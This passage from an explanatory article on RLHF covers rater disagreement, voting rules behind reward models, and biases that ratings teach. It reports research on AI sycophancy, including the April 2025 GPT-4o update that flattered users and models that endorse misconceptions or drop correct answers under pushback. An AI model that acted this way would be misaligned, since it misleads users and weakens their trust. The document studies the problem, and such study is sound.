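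Very short programs greatly improved accuracy on GSM8K. With an empty prompt, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model, to 72.2%. If this program was a prompting script, as most of the shortest were, the script without its prompt took up 3,704 bits, leaving only about 650 for the prompt. With a 151-kilobyte program the model reached 78.4%, and much larger programs did not improve on that substantially.

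Because the definition includes the target score, a task can require only a short program to reach 72% but a very long one to reach 90%. The power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found is therefore compatible with this version of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are more critical of the last-layer test. By their measure, training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit the word "superficial" to what one layer can do.

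### What post-training changes

The researchers repeated the measurements at different stages of training. With the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, their best program solved 67.6% of the mathematics problems. With a randomly initialised version, none of their methods solved more than 1.1%, so the examples were nearly useless without pretraining.

Pretrained models could reach good scores, but sometimes only with very long programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes, roughly a full copy of its parameters) to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%. After post-training, which covers all the later SFT and reinforcement learning, its best score was 82.8%, and making programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of 5 million bits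 to reach its best score. Post-training seems to supply most of what a long program would otherwise have to add.

These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. That makes the jump from 58.4% to 82.8% hard to interpret. Post-training may have added ability, or the search may have missed programs that would have brought out the same ability in the pretrained model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data also included the training sets for both tests, and a model already trained on GSM8K problems needs little help with them. The researchers count only the first training stage as pretraining, so the comparison also appears to include an intermediate stage, which added 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. Human feedback was at most part of the training between the two measurements. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion unique tokens, 50,000 times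 as many as LIMA's examples, and Olmo 3's included reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check.

### Separate answers for facts, skills and standards

The hypothesis is nearly right about facts. Feedback can add new facts, as the news experiment shows, but people have to supply them one at a time, because learning who topped the Spotify chart does not help a model know an election result. Training a model on many unfamiliar facts can also damage what it already knows. When a fact is available, putting it in the prompt can work better than training the model on it.

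However, a short program does not prove that the model already had the facts. Program length measures how much information is missing, and even a small amount can be entirely new. If each of 100 news events took 40 bits to state, the list would take 4,000 bits, less than the program that raised Olmo 3 to 72.2%, but the model would have known almost none of the events beforehand.

Pretraining is indispensable for skills, and human examples mainly make a skill more dependable. The examples do more than fix the format, since reasoning errors kept falling long after format errors had levelled off, and correcting only the last layer missed two-fifths of the gain in mathematics. But none of these experiments shows a model acquiring a skill it had no trace of before. If training takes a model from solving one problem in ten to seven in ten, the model is much more useful, even if every method it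 uses was already in the base model. Whether that counts as new knowledge depends largely on how the term is defined.

The hypothesis is most misleading about standards, such as whether a model should refuse a harmful request or give instructions for it. Choosing between the two takes few bits of information, and the model's last layer can do it. But pretraining does not determine the choice, and neither did training on a thousand good general examples. Someone has to make it, and later fine-tuning for another purpose can undo it.

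## Whose judgement does the model learn when raters disagree?

Raters choose many of the standards a model follows. They never meet and often disagree, and only part of their disagreement is noise.

### Why raters disagree

Two raters can give opposite labels for four reasons. One may have made an error, such as overlooking a wrong date. The request or the rating instructions may be unclear, so the raters interpret them differently. One may know something that the other doesn't. Or they may agree on all the facts but want different things from an answer. More careful raters reduce errors, clearer wording reduces misunderstandings, and shared sources reduce gaps in knowledge, but none of these settles a difference in values. All four kinds of disagreement look the same in the training data, which records only the two opposite labels.

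Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes in two datasets that had several raters per pair of answers. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15%, the split was sharp, with significant preferences on both sides. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the apparent causes, of which a pair could have several:

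| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act like one | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
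| Two ways of refusing | Challenge a prejudiced question gently or bluntly | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A flawed account of an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements don't look like mistakes, but the share assigned to each cause is rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. A rater may prefer the longer answer because they like detail or because they missed an error in it, and the label doesn't record the reason.

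### How instructions decide what a label means

In a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, some raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, while others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices and another on the harmlessness choices. They tested both on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%.

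The two parts covered different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a rater who picks a refusal under one instruction could easily pick the full reply under the other. The label records how one rater applied the developer's standard, and only partly what that rater would personally want.

Developers also shape the labels by choosing raters and discarding data. The choice of raters may matter less than the instructions they share, since InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which makes its raters seem to agree more than they did.

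### What one score does with a divided group

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that a reward model trained on such ratings with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a model that can give each answer any score.

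The reason is fairly simple. As with a single pair, training settles when the opposing pushes on an answer's score balance. The predicted and actual rates at which answer $y$ wins, added up over all comparisons, are then equal:

$$\sum_z \sigma(r_y-r_z)=\sum_z P(y\succ z)$$

The right side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of answers, if an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The left side rises whenever $r_y$ rises, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

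Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 49% prefer B to C and C to A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0.80 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 1.51 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | 0 |

Most raters prefer A to each of the other two, but the reward model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A, when only 49% do. No single set of scores can fit all three splits, because B's score would have to be far above C's while A's was close to both.

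Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives B 58% of the time and A 29%. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives B 99.9% of the time and almost never gives A, even though the raters split almost evenly between the two.

C affects this result even though nobody ranks it first. A would win by 51 to 49 without C, but B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the answers that raters compare. The winner therefore depends partly on which answers the model happened to generate.

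*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with near-duplicates. Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, and each extra version can shift the scores of the others. Giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others fixes this, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

Even routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks answers by how many of the pairwise majority votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two of these votes and B wins one, so A comes first.

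### When the compromise is a good one

Whether B should win depends on what the answers say. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. A argues for the ban, B sets out both sides and C argues against it. B is a sensible compromise here, because every rater puts it first or second, while always giving A would leave 49% of raters with the answer they like least.

Now suppose the user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A warns that the combination is dangerous, B says that effects vary and C says there is no problem. If 51% of raters know that A is right and 49% find it alarmist, the rankings and scores are the same as before, but this time B is a bad answer. Critics of Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

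A majority with little at stake can also outvote a minority with much more at stake, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading a paragraph about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the paragraph benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them prefer the answer without it.

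Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting that condition, but a grant that helps only some users does not. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Even if the averages were known, ranking answers by them could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

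### Whose views the models reflected

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered options, they measured agreement as

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. If everyone picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, agreement is 0.67. These are the averages for one of OpenAI's base models and a later model trained on human feedback:

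| US group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was further than the other model from all four groups, but the difference was smaller for liberals and high earners. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people within any group give different answers. A small $\beta$ can turn a modest lead into this kind of near-certainty, although the two models also differ in pretraining.

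The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the mostly young and educated raters who had worked on InstructGPT. This only suggests that those raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published details of the raters for its commercial models, and AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models' pattern. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model would tell a user in conversation.

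Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, directly tested how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and score the answers. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models reliably. People who asked the same question also disagreed, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

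In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let panels of US participants choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by panels of 100 people drawn from the full sample, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Participants usually compared four answers, and the most popular model was their first choice at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people would still prefer another model, whichever one was chosen.

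Both studies measured models from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since changed their models, raters and training methods, so these results don't show whose views 2026 models reflect.

### Predicting a range of judgements

One remedy is to train the reward model to predict how judgements of an answer vary. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call mean-and-variance, each answer gets an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

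$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that everyone finds acceptable and one that half the raters love and half hate may then have the same average but very different spreads.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can detect disagreement among raters. Each test compared a pair of responses that sharply divided raters with a pair on which they agreed. In MultiPref, a standard reward model's score gap identified the divided pair 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Their own version of the mean-and-variance model identified it 62% of the time. Both models predicted individual raters' choices about 66% of the time, so the extra information did not reduce accuracy, but the mean-and-variance model is still weak at detecting disagreement.

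A developer must then decide how to score an answer that raters disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's mixed data to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judged the answer by the lowest 1% of that range. This method rated the harmful reply to a jailbreak higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The rule gives the raters who object most strongly something close to a veto. That may suit requests for dangerous instructions, but it would probably make a model too cautious with jokes or political essays.

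Evaluations can also penalise a developer who handles disagreement among raters carefully. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, it picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided people, almost exactly as often as on pairs where people agreed. In five of six ambiguous cases where a model asked the user to clarify the request, the judge marked it down.

### A model for each group or person

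Groups that disagree could also have separate models. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues compare this to friends who go to different restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. The comparison doesn't hold when the choice affects everyone. A government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals may come into conflict. Dividing the raters also leaves each model with less data.

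The shortage is worst when the group is a single person. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represent each option in a choice by 4,096 numbers. A handful of choices, each carrying at most one bit, is far too little data to learn a weight for every number. They therefore have a language model list reasons people might choose one option over another and condense these into a few named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. A person's preference model then needs only a weight for each dimension. After each choice, the person can read a description of what the model has inferred and correct it.

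Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Using the named dimensions improved predictions of later choices, and people's corrections improved the predictions further. Chatbot answers, which the experiments with people did not include, may be harder for the method to handle. The dimensions found for these answers captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% in the other areas.

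Personal models take up users' time, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which adapt to a user's group could increase polarisation and create echo chambers.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the vote explicit. Several raters rank the same answers, a voting rule chosen by the developer merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. However, repeated ratings of the same answers add less information than ratings of new ones.

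The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B comes first. Reasonable rules can therefore pick any of the three. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for merging rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of fairness conditions unless one voter dictates the result.

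Raters who know how their scores are combined can also misreport them to change the result. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the scores, the third rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Taking the median prevents this, because the median is 6 either way. Standard RLHF has the same weakness as averaging because it in effect uses Borda count, which also gives voters reasons to misreport.

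A real reward model may contradict even a unanimous preference, because it has to score all answers with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can then rank B above A even though every rater prefers A, since the weights must also fit many other comparisons. The proof does not show how common such cases are, and developers usually train the features as well as the weights.

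Ge and colleagues designed a rule that always respects unanimity and follows the majority on every pair whenever some set of weights makes this possible. They assume complete rankings from every rater, which developers seldom have. A later algorithm, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), can use partial preferences and breaks these two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry training. Running it efficiently with many answers is still an open problem.

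Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to do as well as possible against any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons, without giving each answer a single score. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy gives several answers, each with some probability, but if one answer beats all the others, it always gives that one. In the 51–49 example it would always give A, which 49% of raters like least, so avoiding a single score doesn't guarantee a compromise.

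An easier improvement is to record who gave each rating. If half of the raters prefer A to B, the raters may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposite views. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under fairly mild assumptions. Most raters already make far more than two comparisons, so the main extra work is storing their identities and protecting their privacy.

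### When expertise should settle the matter

Some disagreements should not be settled by vote. If raters disagree about whether two medicines are dangerous together, a pharmacist's label should override the others, because the answer doesn't depend on how many raters believe it. Conitzer and colleagues note that although elections normally count every vote equally, developers could give more weight to experienced raters.

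The case for experts is weaker when every rater knows a little. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 75% of the time. But if a persuasive error misleads them and lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the majority in either case.

A developer can also combine the two by weighting each person's vote. If raters err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The expert's vote then counts as much as the votes of about five raters who are right 60% of the time. To set the weights, the developer needs questions from the same field with known answers.

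Expertise can't settle most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, because they are about personal preferences, such as how long an answer should be. Other disagreements involve both facts and values. One prompt in their data asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. A vet can say which methods injure or frighten an animal, but how much discomfort an owner may cause for the sake of obedience is a question of values. If a developer treats the vet's answer to that question as expertise, the model learns the vet's values as if they were facts.

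It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. Kirk and colleagues point out that people sometimes want things that harm them, such as chatbots that seem human, but that communities also have special knowledge of their own needs. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students know best whether the information is useful. A developer who judged raters by how often they agreed with the majority would mark those students as unreliable.

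## Which unintended lessons do ratings teach?

Raters who disagree about almost everything can still share a habit. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. That preference is too slight to notice in a single comparison, but it persists over thousands of comparisons, while careless mistakes and individual tastes largely cancel out. The reward model learns the shared habit like any other rule and scores the longer answer higher by $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24.

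A small $\beta$ magnifies the gap, as in the earlier examples. If the reference model produces both versions equally often, the optimal policy produces the long one 56% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 92% at $\beta=0.1$.

Ratings can teach a reward model to favor a feature that raters don't care about. If longer answers are more often complete, raters who care only about completeness will choose longer answers more often. If length is easier to detect than completeness, the reward model may then reward length.

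### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured this effect by training reward models on each of three sets of comparisons and running PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Only the WebGPT labels came from hired raters. The Stack Exchange labels came from readers' upvotes, and the RLCD pairs came from prompting a model to write one good and one bad answer.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
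|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers compared answers of similar length, grouped into bands of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, PPO barely raised the reward within a band, and nearly all the improvement came from longer answers. The Stack Exchange model had less room to lengthen its answers because they were already close to the length limit.

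Singhal and colleagues next dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges may have been biased toward length too, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer answers than the length-trained model did, averaging 141 tokens to its 118, but won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description.

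The reward models exaggerated a fairly mild imbalance toward longer responses in the data. They scored the two responses in most training pairs almost equally, and when they strongly favored one, it was usually the longer one. Most of their confident mistakes also favored the longer response. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn from labels that were otherwise hard to predict.

No remedy worked on every dataset. A stronger KL penalty usually shortened the answers, but they remained longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than under ordinary PPO. Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked very well on Stack Exchange, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, and on RLCD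 the correlation with length hardly fell.

Another method added training pairs in which an answer to the right question, even a rejected one, ranked above a good answer to a different question. This cut the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without making the reward models less accurate. The added pairs are easy to rank by content, which encourages the reward model to use it, but the final RLCD model still did worse than with ordinary PPO.

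*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback encourages, reports a clear preference for more verbose answers in later datasets too. The preference appears in MultiPref, PRISM and a set of chatbot-arena votes, and is about twice as strong in MultiPref as in the arena votes. Removing it completely would be a mistake, because some questions need a long answer.

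### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, an assistant that could name John Donne as the author of "Song" credited the poem to Sylvia Plath when the user did.

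To find out whether ratings could have taught this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A simple regression on those features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

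No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped. A length preference of about six points was enough to reshape the WebGPT model.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether agreement is rated above truth. In each case, a user stated a misconception, one answer endorsed it persuasively, and another corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got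 harder.

This test was severe because the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model, and the crowd workers could not look anything up. The workers also did not hold the misconceptions, so some of their errors came from being unable to tell which answer was right rather than from a wish to hear agreement.

The Claude 2 reward model chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model apparently had some ability to tell truth from flattery that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

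### Is a weak preference for agreement harmless?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement that a user's claim deserves from agreement it doesn't, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer sided with the user in three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment has raters in five countries and aims to capture a range of values.

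| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap overall, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Raters' preference for agreement was small and often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was rating and what they were asked to do. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it.

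But even a small preference may do harm. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Longer answers won less often than that in WebGPT, yet PPO more than doubled the length of answers. Raters often had good reason to prefer agreement, but if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model that can't check their claims may still learn only that agreement wins. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but they examined only the labels and did not train models on them.

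### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

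OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The incident is good evidence that user approval can push a deployed model in this direction, but it can't show how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The tests before release also depended on approval. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users responded positively, though their response was unlikely to reveal that the model was seeking their approval.

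On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Science, suggests why short-term feedback is a poor guide. The 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the sycophantic models. A developer who trains on such preferences will reward answers that leave people worse off, even if every user honestly reports which answer they liked.

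### Warmth and mistakes

Developers may want a model to be warm, but training for warmth can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in the Nature paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that such training raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. They trained models directly for warmth, not on ratings, so the study doesn't show that raters cause these errors. It does show a risk of training on ratings if raters prefer warm answers.

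Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar connection when a language model did the judging. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

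The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that favoured the opposite quality. For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows how a well-meant standard can reward deference, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

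### Favourite words

Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025) linked this overuse to human feedback in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared versions of Meta's Llama to find words that became more common after training on human feedback. They then imitated the rating process by showing people variants of the same text with and without some of these words. Participants systematically preferred the variants that contained them.

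A word can spread this way without anyone noticing. A rater who sees "delve" once may find it apt or slightly elegant, and the reward model can then score the word higher in answers on any subject. No single comparison captures the experience of a user who sees it in every second answer. Juzek and Ward also point out that raters and chatbot users may expect different vocabulary.

### Sameness

Training on ratings also makes a model's answers more alike. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but substantially reduced the variety of their output.

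Some of this follows from favouring high-scoring answers. It doesn't explain why variety should shrink among answers that are equally good, since the optimal policy leaves those in their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this part to raters' liking for typical text, meaning text that reads as familiar. They model it as a bonus that grows with the probability the reference model gives an answer:

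$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the liking. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the reference model tells three equally funny ones with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy tells them this often:

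| How often raters prefer a joke that is twice as typical | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 52% | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 59% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

These figures are invented, but they show that raters who choose the familiar joke only 59 times in 100 can produce a model that tells almost no other joke. This can happen even if no rater dislikes variety, because a person comparing two jokes doesn't see that the model told the same one to a thousand other people.

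A model can keep much of its variety after training, even if its usual answers don't show it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered some of this variety by changing only the prompt, which asked the model to list several answers with a probability for each.

The answer pairs that developers show raters also limit variety. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared PRISM with Community Alignment, which gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment explicitly asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in substance. If both answers in every pair recommend a popular beach resort, raters can't show that they would have liked a mountain village.

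### How much do ratings explain?

Some of these habits exist before any training on ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. Two forms of sycophancy they measured increased during reinforcement learning. But when they sampled up to 32 answers from a related model and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest, two forms decreased. Their results don't support the claim that ratings created sycophancy, but training did not remove it, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

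A model can also pick up habits by imitating another model. After fine-tuning on ChatGPT's output, the models that Gudibande and colleagues studied gave lists where the base model rarely had. If raters taught ChatGPT to use lists, these models learned the raters' preference without being rated themselves. OpenAI says its SFT data includes answers written by existing models.

A model's sycophancy also depends on the information it has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no change to the models' parameters. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of another person had little effect.

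The models included several from late 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. They agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, at 34% on average, compared with 14% for users who welcomed it. The users and messages were synthetic, so these rates don't describe everyday conversations. Still, developers presumably trained all 14 models with human or AI feedback, so the wide range suggests that such training doesn't inevitably cause sycophancy.

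### Reading a dataset before training on it

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could test only for biases they had already thought of. Few people would have put "delve" on such a list. Movva and colleagues designed a method that finds features automatically.

The method converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few features at a time, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model names each feature based on example pairs. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

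Across seven datasets, these features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance. Many were specific to one group of raters:

| Dataset | An answer that… | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
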